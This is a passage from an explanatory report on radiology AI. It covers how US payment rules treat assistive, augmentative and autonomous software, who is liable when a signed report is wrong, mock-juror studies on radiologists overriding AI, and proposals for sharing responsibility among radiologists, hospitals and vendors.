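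The American Medical Association, which publishes the CPT codes American physicians use for billing, sorts medical AI into three classes by what the software does. Assistive software detects something relevant, such as a possible nodule, without analysing it or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data to produce a clinically meaningful result, such as the volume of plaque in an artery. Both kinds need a physician's interpretation and report. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion without a physician taking part at the time.

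The association divides autonomous software further by what happens after the conclusion. At the first level the software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must act for anything to happen. At the second it starts the process but alerts a physician, who can override it. At the third, care goes ahead unless a physician takes the initiative to stop it. (A physician's inaction stops treatment at the first level and allows it at the third.)

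Clinics can be paid for using the retinal screener without a physician's reading. Three billing codes cover the evaluation of retinal photographs. Code 92227 covers review by clinical staff at another site, 92228 covers interpretation by a physician, and 92229, introduced in 2021, covers autonomous analysis at the clinic where the patient is. Medicare assigns no physician work to 92229, so the clinic can bill for a finished result, but there is no professional fee. The payment covers the equipment, the software and the staff who take the picture.

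In radiology, newer payments have mostly gone to augmentative software. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per inpatient, for a limited time, for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery. Since January 2026 a permanent code, 75577, has covered software analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and its description requires a physician's interpretation and report. Hospital outpatient departments have received roughly $950 for that analysis, about 19 times the fee for reading a chest CT, although much of it goes to the software company. Software that only marks images, sorts studies or drafts reports usually brings in no separate fee, so a practice has to recover the cost by reading more studies.

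In its proposals for 2027, CMS treats software as a service in its own right, under a category called "software as a medical service". McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* explains that CMS would move laboratory services performed only by an algorithm onto the physician fee schedule, in line with its approach to hospital outpatient payment. If CMS applied the same idea to imaging, it could pay for an algorithm's work on a scan without describing it as part of a physician's reading.

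### Patients' safety or radiologists' income?

A Maryland case gives the best evidence that the payment rules protect patients. Non-physician employees of Alpha Diagnostics read patients' X-rays, and the company attached physicians' signatures to the reports. According to the Justice Department, witnesses testified that two patients died after these employees missed congestive heart failure. The rule that a physician must read the images exists to prevent such errors, and prosecutors could enforce it because the company had claimed payment.

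Enforcement through payment has limits, though. Prosecutors usually learn of unread scans from insiders after the patients have been treated. At The Radiology Group, they learned from a whistleblower's lawsuit, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that the settlement left open whether any patients there had been misdiagnosed. Routine checks look mainly at paperwork. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits Medicare, found that 71% of emergency X-ray reports from 2008 departed from at least one documentation guideline suggested by the American College of Radiology, but this is weak evidence of how carefully anyone had looked at the images.

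The rules arguably also protect radiologists' income. They tie the professional fee to a physician however good the software becomes, and physicians help set its value. A committee convened by the American Medical Association recommends RVUs to CMS, relying heavily on surveys of the specialists who perform each service. CMS asked for views on this process in its 2027 proposal. The Society of Interventional Radiology's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (MPFS) Proposed Rule Summary* records concern about a potential conflict of interest and a suggestion that CMS develop its own experts.

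The rules protect radiologists poorly, which suggests that protecting them is not the purpose. An emergency physician or orthopaedic surgeon can claim the fee for a proper interpretation, and CMS cut radiology's points in 2026 over the profession's objections. The rules could even work against radiologists. If software routinely read normal chest X-rays on its own, CMS could argue that reading them no longer ordinarily required a physician and stop paying physicians for it.

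The rules mainly protect Medicare from paying for a service that nobody performed. Patients benefit when the rules push a physician to look at the images, and radiologists benefit because software cannot collect their fee. How much each group gains depends on how good the software is. As long as physicians catch errors that the software misses, the fee pays for some safety. If physicians added nothing for a class of images, Medicare would be paying only for a signature, and the fee rules contain no test to detect this.

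### Under a fixed budget

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pays most hospital radiologists a salary, and its hospitals work within budgets that mostly do not rise with each signed report. If software cleared a normal X-ray, a hospital would save a radiologist's time without losing a fee. An American practice gains more from software that helps a radiologist read 100 studies instead of 80 than from software that reads 20 studies without a radiologist, because only the first brings in 20 more professional fees. A British department could use either kind of software to shorten its queue.

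The signer does not have to be a physician, either. Radiographers, the British equivalent of technologists, can train to report on images, and they sign many of the NHS's X-ray reports. British radiation law requires someone to record a clinical evaluation of each exposure, but hospitals decide who is qualified to do it. A limited incentive to pay per report remains, since hospitals buy extra readings from outside companies and pay their own radiologists for additional sessions.

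A hospital on a fixed budget has no financial reason to bill for an unread scan, but it also earns nothing extra for having the scan read. In 2017 the Care Quality Commission, England's health inspectorate, reported that in one year more than 20,000 chest X-rays at a Portsmouth hospital had received no formal review from a radiologist or other suitably trained clinician. The hospital had left many of them to junior doctors on the wards, and some of the patients turned out to have lung cancer.

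## Who is legally liable when a signed report is wrong?

If a signed report is wrong, the patient can sue the radiologist by name, but still has to prove carelessness and harm. If software also examined the images, its output becomes evidence that may help either side. At Portsmouth, no radiologist had signed for the unread X-rays, so the hospital was responsible for the failure.

### Proving that a missed finding was negligent

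Suppose the radiologist who read the X-ray of the man with the cough described the spot in his right lung as an old scar. Eighteen months later he coughs up blood, and a CT scan shows a cancer where the spot was. To win a malpractice suit, he must prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused him harm. American and German courts both use this framework, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

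A radiologist's duty to the patient is usually easy to prove, because interpreting the images creates it even if the two never meet, but it can be narrow. Relias Media's *Defense Ruling on Appeal for Radiologist Who Reviewed and Reported Imaging Results* describes a woman who told an employee of an imaging company in 2010 that she had felt a lump in her breast. Her paperwork did not mention the lump, and the radiologist reported a routine mammogram with nothing suspicious. A year later she learned that she had breast cancer, and she later died of it. An appeals court held that the radiologist's duty was to read the images and document the findings, and that the radiologist had done both in line with accepted practice. The report's closing line, which thanked the referring physician for the chance to take part in the patient's care, did not expand that duty.

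Most of the argument is about breach, where the patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances. Missing a visible finding is not automatically a breach, because careful radiologists miss things too. In American trials, each side hires its own experts and a jury chooses between them, while German courts usually appoint an independent expert whose opinion carries great weight.

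American jurors can find it hard to tell an understandable miss from a negligent one. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Leonard Berlin's observation that even a layperson can see a lesion on an X-ray once someone points it out, so jurors struggle to excuse a specialist whose job was to find it. Knowing the outcome makes the lesion look more obvious than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In the case of the man with the cough, a fair expert would check the X-ray from two years earlier. If the spot was the same size then, calling it a scar was reasonable. If it had doubled since, or if the radiologist never opened the older image, the patient has a good argument.

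The patient must also show that the error made a difference. If a surgeon could have removed the tumour when the X-ray was taken, and it had spread by the CT scan, the patient probably lost his best chance of a cure because of the delay. If it had already spread by the X-ray, even a careless radiologist may owe him nothing.

In 2026, a jury in Portland, Oregon, decided that a radiologist's negligence had caused a woman's death, according to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*. The radiologist had missed a mass on her annual breast-screening scans two years in a row. In June 2026, a jury in Maine awarded $23 million to a man who is paralysed from the chest down. He alleged in his lawsuit that a radiologist had missed signs of pressure on his spinal cord about a month before his diagnosis, according to Allen's (2026) *Aroostook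 County jury awards $23M in medical malpractice case*.

### The software's opinion as evidence

Suppose detection software had also examined the man's X-ray. It could have been right or wrong about the spot, and the radiologist could have followed or overridden it. If the spot was an early cancer, the four combinations work out as follows.

| Software | Radiologist | Patient | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
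| Right: marks the spot | Follows it | Has a CT scan and early treatment | None |
| Right: marks the spot | Overrides it | Learns of the cancer 18 months later | Strong, because the mark is evidence |
| Wrong: marks nothing | Follows it | Learns of the cancer 18 months later | An ordinary missed-finding claim |
| Wrong: marks nothing | Overrides it | Has a CT scan and early treatment | None |

When a radiologist overrides a correct mark, the jury must still decide whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have dismissed the spot. But the patient's lawyer can show jurors an image on which the software had boxed the cancer before the radiologist signed. Some institutions keep the software's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The defence could reply that marks are often wrong, as most were in the earlier breast-screening example. A reason the radiologist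 wrote down at the time, such as "unchanged since the previous X-ray", would also help the defence.

If the software and the radiologist both miss an abnormality, the software's error is a poor excuse for the radiologist's. The FDA bases its categories for assistive AI on the assumption that a clinician reviews the whole image, so a radiologist who relied on the software alone did not do the job. The defence might still argue that the abnormality was hard to see, since a good program missed it too.

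If the spot was a scar, only the patient whose radiologist followed a false alarm could be harmed. He might have an unnecessary CT scan and then a biopsy, in which the needle can collapse a lung. He would struggle to win a lawsuit, because most radiologists would have recommended a CT scan for a spot that looked suspicious.

### If using AI becomes normal practice

The standard of care compares a physician with other physicians, so departing from their usual practice is risky if the patient is then harmed. In 2019 the law professor W. Nicholson Price and colleagues applied this standard to medical AI in the journal JAMA. According to HealthExec's summary of their analysis, a physician risks a lawsuit by rejecting an AI's recommendation of the established treatment, or by following its recommendation of an unusual one. The usual treatment is therefore the legally safer choice whatever the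 AI recommends.

This could hold back software that is better than physicians, because its findings would sometimes differ from theirs. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the argument that physicians may reject good recommendations for fear of liability, harming some patients. In radiology, the problem would arise if a program learned to find cancers in tissue that looks normal to a person. A radiologist who ordered a biopsy based only on the program's output would be doing something most colleagues would not do.

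The standard of care can change as practice does. If most departments used detection software for lung nodules, a patient could argue that a department without it fell below the standard. A radiologist who overrode one of the software's marks would need a better reason than not having seen a nodule there. Some legal scholars expect courts eventually to require physicians to use software that demonstrably outperforms them. Price and his colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before penalising physicians for rejecting it.

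However, following common practice does not always protect a physician from liability. Tacconelli and his colleagues describe a long shift in both countries from judging physicians by customary practice to judging them by what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. If radiologists generally came to approve software drafts after a glance, a court could still find this negligent.

### Hospitals and vendors as defendants

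The patient's lawyer will usually look for defendants besides the radiologist. A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence, although many American radiologists work for independent groups. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying software unsuited to its patients or by ignoring signs that an update had made the software worse. Patients often sue everyone involved. *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* (Stempniak, 2026) reports on a Georgia complaint that names a hospital and two companies that provide remote services.

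The hospital is a more natural defendant than the radiologist when triage software fails. If the software does not flag a CT scan that shows a stroke, and the radiologist correctly reads it two hours later, the radiologist has made no error. The delay came from how the hospital organised its queue. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experts' concern that AI systems could misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge.

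A patient could also sue the software's maker under product liability law, arguing that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that FDA clearance through the 510(k) route does not generally block such claims. The physician's role in the decision is a bigger obstacle for the patient. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which most American states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a maker meets its duty to warn patients by warning the physician. The maker can also argue that the harm came from the physician's independent judgement. The FDA's rules for assistive AI strengthen that argument because they describe products that leave the diagnosis to a clinician.

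Contracts can strengthen a developer's defence. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful death case about software that screens for heart problems. The software's licence said that the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court relied on this in the developer's favour, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The opinion published by FindLaw shows that the court affirmed the lower court's judgment only in part and sent the rest back, so the ruling did not end the case. HLC advises companies to make clear in marketing and training that their tools do not replace independent medical decisions.

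Opaque software also makes it difficult for patients to prove that an error was foreseeable, according to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024). Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. They advise hospitals to negotiate licences carefully, since a licence can shift liability towards the hospital or away from it.

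Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It also wanted hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require physicians to use a particular product that causes harm.

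### What courts have decided so far

As of late November 2026, no publicly reported court decision or lawsuit appears to center on software that reads radiology images. The nearest cases involve other kinds of medical software. Two American patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI functions to it in 2021. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Medical AI Reaches Court* (2026) reports that on September 21, 2026, a Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's request in a dispute over redacted documents. The ruling did not address whether the system had harmed anyone, and Acclarent's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

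Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. On that pattern, lawsuits over imaging AI should have started by now. They may exist without being publicly known, because most malpractice claims settle privately. The Portland family turned down several settlement offers that would have barred them from discussing the case. Patients also have little reason to bring up the software, since it is easier to prove that a radiologist missed a visible tumour than that a program was defective.

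### Insurance and the vendor's promise

Malpractice insurance normally pays for a physician's legal defence and for damages, so insurers can restrict what a practice does even where the law permits it. Mousa, in her article on why AI isn't replacing radiologists, reports that policies often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed and authenticated, and exclude diagnoses that software has issued on its own. One insurer, Berkley, calls its version an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Mousa's article does not establish how many practices have such a clause.

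An insurer might reasonably be cautious even if software were as accurate as a radiologist, because a faulty update could cause the same miss at hundreds of hospitals in a month and produce many claims at once, whereas a radiologist's mistakes affect only that radiologist's patients. If the insurer excluded images read only by software, a practice that let software clear normal chest X-rays would itself have to pay for a missed cancer. A physician's review and signature would restore the coverage, even if the physician had no real chance of seeing the cancer.

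According to Mousa, Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal screener, carries product liability insurance and indemnifies clinics, meaning it promises to cover the cost of a misdiagnosis if the clinic followed the device's label. A clinic that used the device on a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy would not be covered. HeartWise's licence instead left responsibility with the clinic.

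The retinal screener is a manageable risk for its maker because its permitted use is so narrow. A company that offered the same indemnity for chest X-rays would take on liability for errors involving any disease that can appear on one. The indemnity also only determines who pays for an error, and does not provide a second reading of the patient's photograph.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Because courts have said little about this question, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the predictions of Price and his colleagues on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

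In both experiments, a physician treated a woman with ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's AI system. The AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants in the later experiment rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The American averages are easiest to understand when grouped by the dose the patient received.

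| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the physician's rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.29 points. Price and his colleagues were right that departing from normal care is risky, but physicians were also rated higher for following the AI's advice than for rejecting it. The German physicians also rated a colleague who rejected AI advice to give standard care as less reasonable than one who accepted it (5.31 against 6.03). These differences are modest and come from a single story about chemotherapy, which involves a treatment decision rather than the reading of an image.

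In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked participants, in effect, whether a radiologist who missed a diagnosis was liable. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed missed on a CT scan, and another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case.

In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with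 AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

The other two versions also told participants how often the AI was wrong. Where the AI had missed the bleed, they learned its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are mistaken. (In the breast-screening example, this would be nine in 8,955, or 0.1%.) With this information, the share siding with the patient fell from half to about a third. Participants may have thought a bleed missed by a very reliable program was hard to see. They were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know it isn't.

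A second study by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, presented 282 mock jurors with the same brain bleed, which the AI flagged and the radiologist missed, but varied when the radiologist read the scan. In one version, the radiologist read it once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

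Two readings take more time and suit some software better than others. A radiologist can read a scan before turning on the detection marks, but drafting software would have to hide its draft until the radiologist finished a first reading, which would eliminate much of the time savings. Nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI has also missed the finding (AJMC, 2026).

People answering questions about a written story may decide differently from real jurors, who listen to rival experts for days and then argue with one another. In a real trial, a defence lawyer would also try to explain how often flags are false. Even so, the results may influence cases that never reach a jury, because lawyers decide what to offer in a settlement partly by guessing how jurors would react. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, mentions this as one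 use for the findings.

### Why agreeing is safer than overriding

In the brain-bleed experiment, 73% of participants blamed a radiologist who overrode a correct AI, while 50% blamed one who agreed with a wrong AI, though the patient suffered the same injury in both cases. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, summarise the study as showing that agreeing with a wrong AI protected the radiologist no more than using no AI, so the main effect was a penalty for disagreeing.

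Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who is fairly sure a flagged spot is harmless risks a lawsuit by dismissing it and almost nothing by recommending another scan. The extra scan causes the patient worry and discomfort, and the patient or insurer pays for it.

The legal protection that the American Medical Association wants could widen this gap. If the law protected physicians who used AI as intended, agreeing with the AI would become even safer, but physicians who overrode it might not be protected. Physicians have a fair reason to want this protection, since they can be blamed for a system they barely control, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A law that also protected reasoned, documented disagreement would be less likely to discourage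 physicians from using their own judgement.

In the breast-screening example, 994 of the 1,045 women the software flagged had no cancer, and a radiologist could spare many of them a recall by overriding the software. But if one of the women the radiologist cleared did have cancer, her lawyer could use the software's flag as evidence. Recalling all 1,045 women would leave no overridden flags to use as evidence, but it would send 994 women without cancer for tests they did not need.

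## Does the signer take the blame for errors they could not prevent?

A radiologist who overrides a software flag has made a decision and can try to defend it. Blame is harder to justify when the signer had no real chance of catching the error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

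### A reactor, an airliner and a test car

Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters where the accident began.

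Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, so the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning, which then sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

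Elish argues that pilots get blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having failed. The FDA's categories for assistive AI could have a similar effect in radiology, because a company can say that its product worked as cleared.

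Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

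The operators made real mistakes in all three cases, which Elish does not deny. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and rarely to the designers or managers. Her evidence is mostly headlines and official reports about a few famous accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens. She also says she is describing public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. A missed cancer also comes to light slowly, but the radiologist is easier to blame because they had the image on the screen.

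### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply Elish's idea to British medical law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from AI developers as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They object to software that gives a recommendation the clinician can only accept or replace. For example, a diabetes program might recommend insulin to a doctor who does not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. NHS guidance nonetheless requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

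A patient can usually prove a clinician's negligence more easily than a software defect, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. Under English product law, which dates from 1987, software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product. A clinician who loses can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but faces the same obstacles, and the developer's contract may rule this out.

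Lawton and his colleagues were less worried about radiology, because most of its software at the time marked images and left the report to the clinician. Software that drafts the report brings radiology closer to the accept-or-replace arrangement they criticise. They predict how the law would work and do not count actual cases. Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust and, in his declaration of interests, calls himself "a potential liability sink".

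### Four conditions for fair blame

These cases suggest that blaming a signer is fair only if the signer had access to the evidence the machine used, time to examine it, knowledge of where the machine tends to fail, and freedom to refuse its output without penalty. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) issued nonbinding guidance with similar criteria for AI that performs clinical functions. It advises health care providers to assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

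Whether a radiologist can check a finding can depend on the software, as two versions of the same case show. In the first, software drafts the report on the man with the cough and labels the spot in his right lung an old scar. In the second, a different program reports that he probably has an early cancer in his left lung, which looks clear to every radiologist. The program's maker says it detects patterns people cannot see.

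When checking the draft, the radiologist has the same image as the software and may also have the X-ray from two years ago. With the second program, the radiologist cannot see the pattern in the image, so looking harder does not test the program's claim. A coloured overlay might show which area influenced the result, but Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that knowing what a model looks at does not tell a clinician how far to trust it.

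A radiologist needs enough time to read the X-ray and compare it with the older one before agreeing with the draft. The employer largely controls that time through workload and targets, and it shares responsibility for missed findings if it staffs shifts on the assumption that radiologists will approve drafts in seconds. A few more minutes would not help with the hidden cancer, because the radiologist would need a CT scan, and perhaps another some months later, to find out whether the software was right.

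If the vendor disclosed that its drafting software often missed spots behind the heart, the radiologist could look there first. An average accuracy figure would not reveal this weakness. Gitau, who works on software that classifies bone-marrow cells, gives the example of a model that puts the chance of one cell type at 52% and of another at 48%. If the software reports only the likelier type, the doctor sees a firm answer and can't tell that the two types were almost equally likely. A draft radiology report that says "old scar" could hide similar uncertainty.

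For the second program, the signer has little information besides error rates. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with the man's result turn out to have cancer. The radiologist could tell him that his risk is about 30%, but could not know whether he was one of the 30. Even the 30% figure would need checking after each software update.

A radiologist can refuse an AI draft by deleting or rewriting it, but rewriting takes longer than accepting, and Bettelheim reported that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overrode a correct AI. On November 9, 2026, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants protection for physicians who use AI as intended, and together the two would make the legal risks of agreeing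 and refusing more equal. But if legislators wrote the protection for refusing too broadly, it would also cover a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without looking at the image.

Legal protection would not help much with the second program, because a radiologist could reject its result only by saying that the lung looks clear, which the maker already concedes.

A radiologist who has enough time and knows the drafting software's weaknesses can fairly take the blame for missing a visible cancer. It would be unfair to blame a radiologist for the second program's error about a pattern nobody could see. The radiologist would still be responsible for telling the patient's doctor about the result and recommending sensible follow-up.

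### Why radiologists might deserve the responsibility

The operators Elish describes faced emergencies with misleading or confusing instruments, whereas a radiologist usually has a readable image and can ask a colleague or recommend another scan. This is a good reason to reject the comparison for most current radiology software. A signer who could have checked the draft but did not is careless, and calling that person a moral crumple zone would excuse the carelessness.

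Radiologists train for years to carry this responsibility, their pay reflects it, and many accept it. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, nine would take full responsibility for AI-related errors, four were unsure, and four thought developers should be accountable, particularly for AI that works without supervision. Medical Economics (2025) described similar views among 18 American and European surgeons, some of whom wanted to share responsibility if they had followed the AI's instructions properly. Both groups are very small, and most of the radiologists were thinking of software that supports their own reading. Their willingness to take responsibility does not make blame fair if they cannot check the AI's work.

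Radiologists can reject an individual result, but they may not be able to reject a bad tool. The hospital usually chooses the product, and an employed radiologist may have no say over the contract or the next update.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* disputes the view that legal blame hardly matters because the employer normally pays. It argues that a lawsuit can still harm a clinician professionally and personally, and that developers who never pay have little reason to improve their products beyond what is profitable. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

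The best argument for a single signer is that it helps the patient. Programmers, executives, hospital buyers and clinicians may all contribute to one error, and each can blame the others. A signed report gives the patient a name to start from and someone who can explain the decision. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* notes that software cannot take this role because it is not a moral agent, and Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold people accountable. But those people could include the executive who released the software or the manager who bought it. Patients need someone who must answer to them, and that person need not be the last one to have handled the report.

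### Who wants the radiologist to stay responsible

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, says hospitals could already replace many radiologists with AI if regulations allowed it. He would save money by doing so, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI*.

In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth argues that without a radiologist there is no clear chain of accountability. Hospitals, clinicians and vendors could then dispute who was responsible, and vendors already disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. Seth is a neuroradiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has a professional and a commercial interest in radiologists keeping their role.

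His warning is a reasonable description of current contracts, but vendors choose to disclaim responsibility, and the retinal screener's maker has instead agreed to indemnify clinics. Hospitals could demand similar terms before letting software report on images without a radiologist. If a vendor refused, that would be some evidence of how confident it is in its product.

Rad AI's *If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?* calls the radiologist "the last point of accountable ownership" and says that accountability concentrates when someone misses a finding. Elish describes much the same arrangement and objects to it. Rad AI presents this accountability as a reason to keep radiologists, but the arrangement also suits any vendor whose customers answer for the results.

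### Sharing responsibility

Suppose the software drafts "old scar", the radiologist signs the report, and the patient later seeks $1 million for the delay in diagnosing his cancer. There are several ways to divide responsibility, and they differ in who pays and what the patient has to prove.

| Remedy | Who pays | What he must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Radiologist, hospital and vendor, by share of fault | What each did wrong, and the harm it caused |
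| Vendor indemnity | Vendor, within the contract's terms | Usually the same as in an ordinary claim |
| No-fault compensation | A common fund | That the delay harmed him |
| Signature stating what was checked | Depends on who was responsible for the unchecked part | Usually the same, but with a clearer record |

The AMA's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system is outside their control. The argument is fair, but the AMA represents physicians and openly supports limits on their liability for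 AI errors in its comments on the White House's AI action plan.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that sharing liability by fault is difficult when nobody can explain the software's mistake. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours strict liability, which avoids part of this problem because the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. European product law is also moving towards holding developers liable. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the EU's 2024 product liability directive. Cognizant is a consulting firm that advises companies on such technology.

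A vendor's indemnity would help the radiologist only if it covered errors the radiologist had approved. With an assistive product, the vendor could refuse to pay by arguing that the radiologist had not reviewed the whole image. A broader indemnity would cover more claims but might make radiologists less careful.

No-fault compensation pays an injured patient from a common fund without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand has a national scheme like this for treatment injuries. It would spare the man a dispute between experts over whether the miss was excusable, though he would still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped him. But the payment does not by itself make anyone explain the error or fix the software. Lawton and colleagues discuss a related proposal, in which clinicians and developers would pay into a shared insurance pool.

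A signature that states what the radiologist could and could not confirm would cost less than any of these. Gitau recommends that doctors document that they have confirmed AI recommendations before these enter the medical record. For the man with the cough, the radiologist might write, "I reviewed the images and compared the spot with the earlier X-ray." For the program said to detect hidden cancers, an honest statement would be, "I could not confirm this result from the image." The hospital should then use that result to make decisions only if it or the vendor accepts responsibility for it.

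Such statements could easily become standard text that radiologists approve without reading, so a hospital would need viewing records to check them, and would have to keep those records long enough for missed findings to come to light. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs that AI systems generate for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for the man with the cough, who learned of his cancer after 18 months.

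## How often are signed reports wrong, and how is that measured?

A radiologist's record of comparing a spot in a patient's lung with an earlier X-ray doesn't show that "old scar" was the right answer. To find that out, someone has to re-read the image or wait to see whether the patient falls ill, and the two methods give very different error rates. Published rates run from under 1% to over 30%. Most of them can be true at once because researchers counted different reports and checked them against different standards.

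### All studies or only the abnormal ones

The two most quoted figures in writing on radiology are error rates of 3–5% in everyday work and about 30% in retrospective studies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, by the Irish radiologist Adrian Brady, attributes both to Leonard Berlin. The claim that radiologists make 40 million errors a year, which Knowable Magazine repeated in 2026, is based on the everyday rate rather than a count of errors. Someone multiplied 4% by an estimated one billion imaging studies a year worldwide.

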